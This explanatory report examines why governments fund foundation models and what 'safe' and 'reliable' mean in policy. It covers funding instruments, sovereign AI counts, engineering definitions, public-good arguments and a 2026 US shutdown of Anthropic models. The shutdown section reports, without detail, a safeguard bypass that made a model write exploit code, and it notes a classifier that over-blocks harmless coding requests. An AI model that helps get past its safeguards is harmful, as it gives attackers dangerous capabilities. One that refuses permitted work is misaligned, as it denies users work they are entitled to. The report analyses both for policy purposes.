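# Why governments fund safe and reliable foundation models, and what policy means by "safe" and "reliable"

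## Foundation models, public funding, and the words "safe" and "reliable"

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence model, trained on broad data, that can be adapted to many tasks. Foundation models underlie coding assistants, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "agents" that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer. Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all the most capable ones. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, dozens of governments elsewhere have begun funding their own models. They often promise that these models will be safe, reliable or trustworthy. Britain's government used the words "safe and reliable" when it announced its fund in 2023.

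Governments usually call this effort sovereign AI, a term without an agreed meaning. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines it as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found people applying the term to national language models, domestic chip factories and rules on where companies may store data. The narrower term "publicly funded model" means a foundation model whose development a government funds through grants, computing time, contracts or equity, whether or not the government controls the result.

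### How developers make a foundation model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. Developers gather a huge amount of text, often with code and images, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It predicts the next token in a passage, and the training software compares that prediction with the real token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real token more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. It can continue a text fluently, but it will not dependably answer a question or decline a dangerous one.

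Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build Singapore's SEA-LION models or Switzerland's Apertus, describe how much training a large model takes in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens with 4,096 Nvidia chips, which took roughly 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). Published figures like these often cover only the final training run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole development, including failed experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run.

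Post-training turns the raw model into a usable one. Developers train it on examples of instructions paired with good answers, and then on judgments about which of two answers is better. This stage produces most of what users notice as the model's manner, including what it refuses to do. Developers also try to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and train it to avoid the failures they find. The 2026 International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

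The last step is release. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. This choice affects safety. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update of 2025 describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that one failed safeguard does less damage. A company that hosts its own model can apply safeguards at all three stages. Once it has published the weights, it cannot monitor or recall other people's copies, and anyone with modest computing power can try to train away the model's refusals.

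Many developers skip the expensive first stage of training and instead continue training a base model, usually one with open weights, on their own data. For example, the developers of SEA-LION's 70-billion-parameter version started from Meta's Llama, continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, and then tuned the model on 12.3 million English instruction pairs and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages. According to the figures in Lu and colleagues, this took about 76,000 GPU hours, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus needed at the same size. The ratio is approximate because the chips were not all of the same type. The saving also depended on computing that Meta had already done. Meta spent about 6.4 million GPU hours on its own 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

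A team that adapts an existing model owns the altered weights and can decide where to run them, but it did not choose the original training data and usually cannot inspect it, because most "open-source" models release only their weights. The team is also bound by the original model's licence. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, with only 3 and 7 billion parameters, partly because the first Llama's licence did not allow commercial use. When better models with looser licences appeared, the team switched to adapting them. The Swiss team instead trained its model from scratch. It had a new public supercomputer with about 11,000 chips to use, and it wanted a model trained with respect for data owners' rights, which no existing base model could offer.

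### How states pay, and what control the money buys

A grant pays a developer to do specified work, and the state influences that work through the conditions it attaches. Grants vary enormously in size. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that Sweden's government put about $560,000 into the GPT-SW3 models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which presents an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that South Korea gave grants to a consortium under SK Telecom for A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, while SK Telecom bought the chips itself. The developer normally keeps the staff, the technical decisions and the finished model, so a safety requirement left out of the grant agreement is hard to add later.

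Free computing time works differently, since the state owns or rents the machine and decides who may use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. The state has a lot of control when it allocates the hours but little afterwards. The multilingual model BLOOM, for example, is not a French government model, even though Hugging Face, an American company, and other organisations trained it on the French government's Jean Zay supercomputer.

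Governments procure models in two ways. The more common is to buy access to a finished product, as the US Department of Defense and the Australian government have done with OpenAI. If a government buys access through an API, the vendor can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or suspend the service. A dedicated copy in a government-approved cloud at least keeps the version fixed, but neither option gives the buyer any say over training. The other way is to contract for the development of a model, which lets the state write its own specification. Only this second kind of procurement produces a publicly funded model in the sense used here. The methodology of CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) similarly excludes purchases of off-the-shelf access, even to a fine-tuned product, unless they add materially to domestic capability.

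A government that buys equity in a company becomes a part-owner. Chavez reports that the French and German governments supported the 2023 financing rounds of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and that Canada's government led a round for Cohere. A shareholder can vote and sometimes appoint a director or block a foreign takeover, but a minority stake does not let a ministry decide which requests the company's model refuses.

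Finally, a government can run the laboratory itself. The United Arab Emirates built its Falcon models at a state-backed institute. Singapore funded SEA-LION through the national programme AI Singapore with about $52 million, and Taiwan gave its TAIDE project $7.4 million. In these cases the state, or an institute with a public mandate, chooses the data, the post-training and the terms of release. Even so, Lu and colleagues note that such institutes keep technical autonomy, so ministers have only indirect control over engineering decisions.

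Control over a model depends on both who builds it and how. Taiwan's government set up TAIDE itself, which gave it more authority over the project than the Korean state had over A.X K1, but it built the model on Llama and so inherited Meta's choices about data. A private Korean telecoms company trained A.X K1 from scratch, so its developers knew more about what went into their model. Neither state kept much control over how the models were used once the developers had published the weights.

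### How many governments are doing this

CNAS keeps the fullest count of government-supported model projects, excluding those in the United States and China. To be counted, a project needs a material government contribution and a documented instrument, such as a contract or grant agreement. A minister's endorsement does not qualify. If a project discloses its budget, the public share must be at least $250,000, a threshold deliberately set low to include small countries.

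As of January 2026, the index held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), by the index's co-author Pablo Chavez, analyses the 50 that are language models. Developers have disclosed how they built 40 of them. They built 17 from scratch, 19 on an existing open-weight base, and 4 both ways. Developers have released the weights of 37 of the 50 models, 26 under permissive licences and 11 with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and have announced that they will release the weights of another 6. Three models are clearly closed, and the status of the other four is unclear.

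The total has grown quickly since. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), published in August with data to the end of June, counts 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. Data centres and computing programmes made up 80 percent of the projects added in the first half of the year. About 63 of the 184 projects involve models. CNAS's figures for how many of these train models from scratch differ slightly. The index lists 21, a third of the model total, while the August commentary puts the share at about 40 percent. These models are also small by current standards. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

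The index counts projects and is a poor guide to funding. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the investment governments have disclosed, and those totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

### Safety, reliability and security in engineering

AI policy takes much of its vocabulary from two documents. The first is ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and lists reliability, safety and security among its separate characteristics. The second is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The ISO/IEC specification is under review, and NIST is revising its framework after the White House told it in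 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of those subjects affects the definitions that follow.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, lists "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately. It quotes ISO/IEC definitions for the first two. A reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a stated period under stated conditions. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

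A system can be reliable without being safe, and safe without being reliable. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for some forty years, has long argued this. In her example from *Engineering a Safer World*, a chemical plant may make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The two properties can also conflict, as when a machine that shuts down at the first sign of trouble protects people but fails to do its work. She concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. This need not contradict Leveson's view, because a system that never hurts anyone and never works is safe, but nobody would trust it with a task.

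Language models can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. A coding assistant specified to produce working code for any request would be reliable but unsafe if it always did so, even when a user asked for software to break into a hospital's network. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a language model for traditional Chinese. Chavez recounts that when asked about National Day, the model answered October 1, which is China's national day, not Taiwan's. The answer was wrong and politically embarrassing, but it endangered nobody's life, health or property, so by the engineering definitions the model was unreliable but, in that use, safe. A model that refused half of all harmless questions would also be safe but unreliable, with its refusals serving the same function as the emergency shutdown.

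The words "in that use" matter because the same software can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. Leveson argues in her column in Communications of the ACM that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, never of software alone. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe there, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, and the rocket exploded. Similarly, a language model that gets some facts wrong does little damage in a quiz, but with the same error rate in a city's legal advice service, people who follow its advice may break the law. Lu and colleagues report that unreliable advice led New York City to shut down a legal chatbot that had cost over $600,000.

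Both definitions are awkward to apply to a foundation model. Reliability is relative to a requirement, and a general-purpose model has no single one. Safety is relative to defined conditions, and the developer of an open-weight model does not know where others will run it. "Reliable" is testable only when someone specifies the task, the acceptable error rate and the circumstances, and "safe" only when someone specifies the harms and the setting.

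Security also considers adversaries. Systems engineers define it as protection against "intentional subversion or forced failure", wording that SEBoK's *Security (glossary)* (2025) takes from NATO. For information, ISO/IEC specifies confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody can tamper with it) and availability (the people entitled to it can get it). A thief who copies a company's secret weights breaches confidentiality, and an attacker who slips poisoned documents into the training data breaches integrity. A user who asks the coding assistant for hospital-hacking software is not attacking the model, so that case belongs under safety, although policy documents often classify it as security. Most publicly funded models have weights that are free to download, so the weights are not secret, and the remaining security work is to protect the training data, the authenticity of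 the published copies, and the servers and private records of whoever runs the models.

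## The argument that public money makes models safer

Governments that promise a safe model assume that public money will make it safer than the private models people already use. Supporters of public funding give five main reasons. Private developers spend too little on safety. Safety research benefits everyone, so too few companies pay for it. A state that builds models learns how to regulate them. A public model is accountable to citizens. People will adopt AI only if they trust it. Each reason is at least partly right about the problem, but a government could also respond by passing a law, changing liability rules or paying for research.

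### Why markets underprovide safety

When a criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing fraud emails, the victims lose money and the chatbot's developer usually does not. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Arthur Pigou made the classic case for state action in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), arguing that businesses do too much of what harms outsiders unless the state makes them take the harm into account, for example through a tax. By the same reasoning, an AI developer will spend only enough on safety to protect itself from lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity.

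Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety measure costs a developer $40 million and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The measure prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $25 million and other people would bear $75 million. Society would gain a net $60 million, but the developer would spend $40 million to save $25 million, so it skips the measure. The table gives the developer's costs under different policies, also with invented numbers.

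| Policy | Developer's cost with the measure ($ million) | Developer's cost without it ($ million) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | Skips it |
| Liability for all the harm | 40 | 100 | Takes it |
| Legal requirement, with an expected fine of 20 | 40 | 45 | Takes it |
| Subsidy of 20 for the measure | 20 | 25 | Takes it |
| State funds a separate model | 40 | 25 | Skips it |

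Funding a separate model does not change the private developer's incentives, but it could reduce harm by drawing users away. If the public model were perfectly safe and attracted a tenth of the private model's users, and harm fell in proportion, it would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The $20 million subsidy would prevent all $100 million. The public developer also has to take the measure, and a research institute that would bear none of the harm has even less financial reason to do so than the company had. Its grant or the law would have to require it.

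In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the best-known criticism of Pigou's approach, Ronald Coase argued that a market failure does not by itself justify a particular government remedy, because governments also make mistakes and cost money. Policymakers should instead compare the full costs of each arrangement, including doing nothing. The cheaper remedies in the table have weaknesses. Liability works if the developer escapes most of the cost only because victims cannot sue. It fails if the developer owns just $2.5 billion, because no court can collect $10 billion from it. Its expected loss then remains 1 percent of $2.5 billion, or $25 million, even if victims can sue. Regulation or compulsory insurance works better against such a company. But regulators have to know which measures work and be able to check that the developer took them, and a subsidy requires the same knowledge.

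Funding a model makes more sense when national law cannot reach the private developers, or when safety has to be built in from the start. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) make the second point in *Position*, which argues for "public AI", meaning models and computing services that accountable institutions run as public infrastructure. Several of them work for organisations that build or host such models. They note that developers make critical safety decisions while choosing data and pretraining, so much of a model's safety is already fixed by the time anyone releases the weights. This supports training from scratch, but gives little support to adapting an existing base model, as many publicly funded developers do.

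Regulation is the obvious alternative to public funding as a way to make models safer. Tan and colleagues accept that regulation is essential and can curb harmful behaviour, but say it does little to guarantee access, usability or equal participation. That may well be true, but it is an argument for wider access to AI. On the narrower question of preventing harm, they treat public models as complementing regulation by demonstrating good practice.

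A well-funded public competitor could also make models less safe by pushing private laboratories that fear losing their lead to shorten their testing. The usual answer is that public models are too far behind to have this effect. Most are small, and Tan and colleagues themselves call the quality of recent European ones "unremarkable" beside Chinese and American open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. This answer undercuts the claim that public models will displace less safe ones, because a model too weak to worry the leading laboratories is also too weak to take many of their users. Smaller countries can influence the race in other ways. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, argues that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democracies shape it. The roles it lists include supplying chips, testing models independently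 and verifying international agreements, none of which requires a national model.

### Safety research as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published safety research fits this definition well. If a laboratory discovers how to detect that a model is deceiving its operators and publishes the method, every other developer can use it for free. The laboratory pays the whole cost and gets a fraction of the benefit, so companies will fund less of this research than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. They do fund some, because it protects their own products and reputations.

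A model is less clearly a public good. Anyone can copy open weights without using them up, but running a large model takes chips and electricity that somebody must pay for. Tan and colleagues therefore describe leading models as "impure public goods" and compare them to a free library so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything. A public model that users can reach only through an API is further from a public good, because its operator can refuse access to anyone.

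Tan and colleagues acknowledge that open models are often less safe than closed ones. Many began as research projects, and volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot keep paying for red teaming and post-release monitoring. They treat this as a reason for public funding, which is fair as long as the funding pays for that work. A grant that covers only the training run would produce another open model with the same weakness.

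The better argument for treating a model as a public good is that researchers need one to study. Outsiders cannot verify a company's safety claims if they do not know what data it used or how it post-trained the model. Often they cannot tell whether they are testing the version the public uses. A public developer can publish the data, the methods and copies of the model saved at different points in training, so researchers can find out when a dangerous ability or a bias appeared.

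However, researchers everywhere can use the same open model, so this does not justify a separate model for each country. Non-profit developers already publish open models, including Pythia and OLMo. Tan and colleagues also complain that Europe divided public computing among so many national projects that none had enough to train a frontier model. They are more hopeful about OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions that has received more than 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers.

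### Paying for safety research instead of models

If research is what is underfunded, a government can pay for research. The results can improve any model, including the private ones that most people use, and the government does not add another competitor to the race. In the invented example, research that cut the cost of the safety measure from $40 million to $20 million would lead the developer to adopt it voluntarily, because the developer would spend $20 million to save $25 million. If research cut the cost only to $30 million, the government would still need a law or a subsidy to get the measure adopted.

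Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, leads an international fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The total is less than Singapore spent on its SEA-LION models. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two aims: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and to design systems that do not attempt them. Researchers can also get computing time. Canada joined as a partner (Government of Canada, 2025), and Australia's AI safety institute is another backer, so several countries share the cost of work that benefits all of them.

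The Alignment Project also has weaknesses as a model for public funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Their support brings in more money, but it makes an institute that tests frontier models partly dependent on frontier developers for the grants it awards. The funding is also irregular. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but now says a similar round that year is unlikely, although it plans other academic grants.

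HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in October, announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research. The same package included £60 million in new money for the state fund that invests in British AI companies.

Another British programme, Safeguarded AI, at first funded both safety tools and AI systems, but later stopped funding the AI systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set it up to obtain mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. Researchers write a formal description of a system and its surroundings, called a world model, and a specification of what counts as safe. An AI system then produces a proof that the controller, the part that makes the decisions, will meet the specification, and a simple trusted program checks the proof. The guarantee depends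 on how accurate the world model is. If the model of a power grid leaves out a type of failure, for example, the proof does not cover it.

ARIA planned to pay a single new organisation to develop the machine learning for this. *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), a funding listing by DevelopmentAid, gives the budget as £18 million. ARIA cancelled the competition in 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The decision is useful evidence for the research-first view, because a public funder that had already set money aside concluded that its own AI development would add little. But the decision concerned specialised systems, and a government that wants a model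 for its national language might reasonably decide otherwise.

ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and aims to show that large groups of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with proposals due by the end of October 2026. The teams build security products, which AI tools then try to verify and a separate red team tries to break.

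LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, falls between research and model-building. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 to design safe and honest AI (Desmarais, 2025, *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer*). Its planned "Scientist AI" would have no memory and no goals of its own, unlike the agents that most companies are building. Philanthropists provided its starting money, and its funds were reported at more than US$35 million in August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). Public support is less certain. In February 2026 Canada's AI minister said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*), but such a letter is not a grant. *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero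 to support AI safety*, a second-hand summary by The Gentle Light, cites an unnamed source who said more than $100 million was under discussion. If Canada pays, it will be funding the development of an AI system whose whole purpose is safety.

Safety research can also make AI more powerful. Dalrymple said that frontier companies want hard new tasks for training their next models, and that ARIA would release its tools openly so the companies could use them to improve formal reasoning. He considered this good for both sides, since better reasoning would make the verification tools more useful. Someone mainly worried about the speed of AI progress might disagree, because funding research may speed up existing competitors even though it doesn't add a new one.

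### Whether building models makes a state a better regulator

Officials who have trained a model should know things that are hard to learn from outside, such as how much a safety measure costs and which tests developers can easily game. Tan and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say that public AI would demonstrate good practice and build it into institutions. The argument is plausible, but ministries rarely train models themselves. They pay a university, company or research institute to do it, and the engineers who gain the knowledge may never work for the regulator.

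The AI Security Institute has developed its expertise without a national model. It has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release and with attracting skilled people despite paying less than companies. They see its main problem as its lack of legal power to compel companies to hand over models, which leaves it relying on their goodwill. Building a British model would not solve this, because owning one model gives a government no right to inspect another.

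The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, but these models lag behind the best closed ones. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government that could examine only open models would therefore learn about new hacking abilities months after companies had released models with those abilities. A public model would shorten that delay only if it were close to the frontier, and hardly any public models are.

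A state that regulates its own model also has a conflict of interest. The ministry that paid for the model will not want to announce that the model is unsafe, and it may write rules to suit itself. The United States had this problem with nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency.

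Tan and colleagues propose a similar separation, in which the organisation that provides the computing power is independent of the one being evaluated. They would also make access for auditors a condition of public funding and require developers to keep fixed copies of each version, so that auditors know exactly what they have tested. They want public AI normally to meet level 3 or 4 on a four-level assurance scale from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Level 1 means limited outside testing, roughly what private companies now allow, and level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Funders have an advantage over regulators because they can write this kind of access into the funding agreement, while regulators have to ask for it. But this covers only the models the state pays for, which are rarely the most dangerous.

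### Whether a public model answers to citizens

A private company answers to its owners and, within the law, can change or withdraw its model as it likes. Tan and colleagues want publicly accountable institutions to host and maintain models instead. Citizens can vote out a government, request its documents or take it to court, and in principle could use these powers to demand a safer model.

In practice, several steps separate voters from a publicly funded model. For example, Switzerland's public institutions trained Apertus, but according to Tan and colleagues its main deployer is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that runs models on donated computing from several countries. A Swiss voter who gets dangerous advice from Apertus through that service has a complaint against a non-profit that no electorate chose. If the voter uses a copy that someone else has altered, the Swiss developers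 cannot correct it. Some governments that fund models, such as the United Arab Emirates, do not face competitive national elections, so citizens cannot hold them accountable for a model by voting them out.

Voters may also want things other than safety. An elected government has good reason to quickly fix an embarrassing mistake, such as the Taiwanese model's wrong date for National Day, but less reason to pay for tests of rare dangers that voters never see.

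Tan and colleagues take seriously the criticism that public bodies are slow, struggle to attract talent and can fall under the influence of the industries they deal with. They reply that well-run public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that governments need only attach better conditions to their existing AI spending, without diverting money from other priorities. The historical examples show that the public sector can do difficult engineering, but they provide little evidence about whether citizens can influence a model's behaviour.

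In advanced economies, fewer people trust their government than trust big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 percent had moderate or high confidence in their government, compared with 64 percent for big technology companies. Confidence was highest in universities, research institutions and healthcare organisations, at 78 percent or more. This suggests that a government that wants public confidence should let a university build the model and give it real independence, which also weakens ministers' control.

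### Whether safety earns the trust that adoption needs

The last argument is that people avoid AI because they do not trust it, so safer models will spread faster and bring larger economic benefits. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* treats public trust as a way to speed up adoption, and British ministers have used the same reasoning. The argument supports public models only if distrust is holding back use, safety measures raise trust, and people notice those measures and associate them with public funding. Large surveys provide some evidence on each point.

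The largest survey is by Gillespie and colleagues, from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025, with about 1,000 in each country, and aimed to match each population by age, sex and region. They asked whether people would be more willing to trust an AI system if various assurances were in place. On average, 83 percent said they would, including 84 percent for monitoring of accuracy and reliability and 74 percent for checks by an independent third party.

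People readily say yes to questions like this. Every item on the list was desirable, none came with a price or slower service, and respondents were predicting their own attitudes. The answers also measure willingness to trust rather than use.

The survey's data on behavior fit the argument less well, because adoption grew rapidly even where trust fell. In 17 countries with comparable results from 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while people's willingness to rely on AI fell in most of those countries. Trust might still matter, since use could have risen faster without the decline. Some of the growth may also reflect pressure at work, as half of employees said they feared being left behind if they did not use AI.

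Of the 27 percent of employees who never used AI at work, 58 percent said AI tools were unhelpful or unnecessary for their jobs, the most common reason. Only 12 percent, or about 3 percent of all employees, said they did not trust the tools. Distrust was more common in some rich countries, including the United States and Australia, where 15 to 20 percent of non-users cited it and it was among the top three reasons. Even there, a government that wanted more people to use AI at work would probably achieve more by making the tools useful than by increasing trust in them.

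Gillespie and colleagues did find that employees who trusted AI more also used it more often. The correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their statistical model of people's attitudes, the strongest predictors of trust were belief in existing safeguards and confidence in the organisations using AI. Trust in turn predicted acceptance, meaning approval of AI's use in society. But all these answers come from a single survey, so they cannot show which came first. People may use AI because they trust it, or come to trust it after using it. Also, 83 percent of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so their belief in safeguards cannot have had much to do with the safeguards that exist.

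A British survey with a stronger sampling method found a similar wish for protection. The research organisation NatCen ran it in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* It used a probability-based panel, which recruits people at random instead of letting them sign up. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) says the researchers deliberately included groups that surveys often miss, such as people with low incomes or few digital skills. The institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent of the 3,513 UK residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent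 in the previous survey.

Greater comfort with AI would not always increase its adoption either, because people do not choose several of the uses in the survey, such as policing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’*, on the earlier survey, found that only 19 percent knew that AI could help assess eligibility for welfare benefits. A claimant cannot decide whether the benefits office uses a model, so making claimants more comfortable would not raise its use, though it might make the decision more acceptable to them. Respondents were also choosing legal protection, and 59 percent in the earlier survey wanted a clear way to appeal to a human against an AI decision. A government can provide both for private models as well as public ones.

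Neither survey measured whether a safety assurance changes what people do. To test that, researchers would need to offer everyone the same model, show only some users a credible assurance, and record how much each group uses the model. To support public funding in particular, the experiment would also need to vary whether a government or a company paid for the model.

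## The argument from dependence on foreign models

Many governments fund a model because they do not want to depend on foreign ones. This reason holds even if a public model is no safer than a private one. The main concern is continued access, so "reliable" here means that no foreign company or government can take the model away, which differs from the engineering meaning. Supporters also want models for military and classified work and for languages that commercial developers serve poorly, and they want to help domestic industry.

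At the extreme, a vendor can completely withdraw a service it hosts. Until recently, the examples came from software other than AI models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. It also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two of the most capable AI models.

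### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them.

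Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that his script, which queried the model about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as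 the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government cited national security but did not publish the directive, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. The fuller explanation comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials. Early coverage, including The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, had linked the order to a different jailbreak posted on X on 10 June.

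Anthropic objected that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow bypass, because applying that standard generally would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

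Anthropic stood to benefit from this account and ran the comparison tests itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports the less sympathetic view that a company that had warned Mythos was too dangerous for general release should expect a government to believe that warning. Other observers suspected a political motive, because in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

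### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing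 for joint research.

The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more coding requests that are harmless and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Users therefore got back a model that was somewhat less reliable in the engineering sense, because officials and the company had put more weight on preventing misuse.

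Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos. *US export controls on Mythos put South Korea's Project Glasswing membership* (Shin, 2026) reports that Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and South Korea's internet security agency had joined barely ten days before the order. They had received their credentials but had not begun using the model. Anthropic had also invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 1 July the European Commission confirmed that ENISA did not yet have access, according to *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026).

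### What governments did next

Washington continued to control access to American models. It asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. In July CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In September the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By 12 October it had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the institute, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

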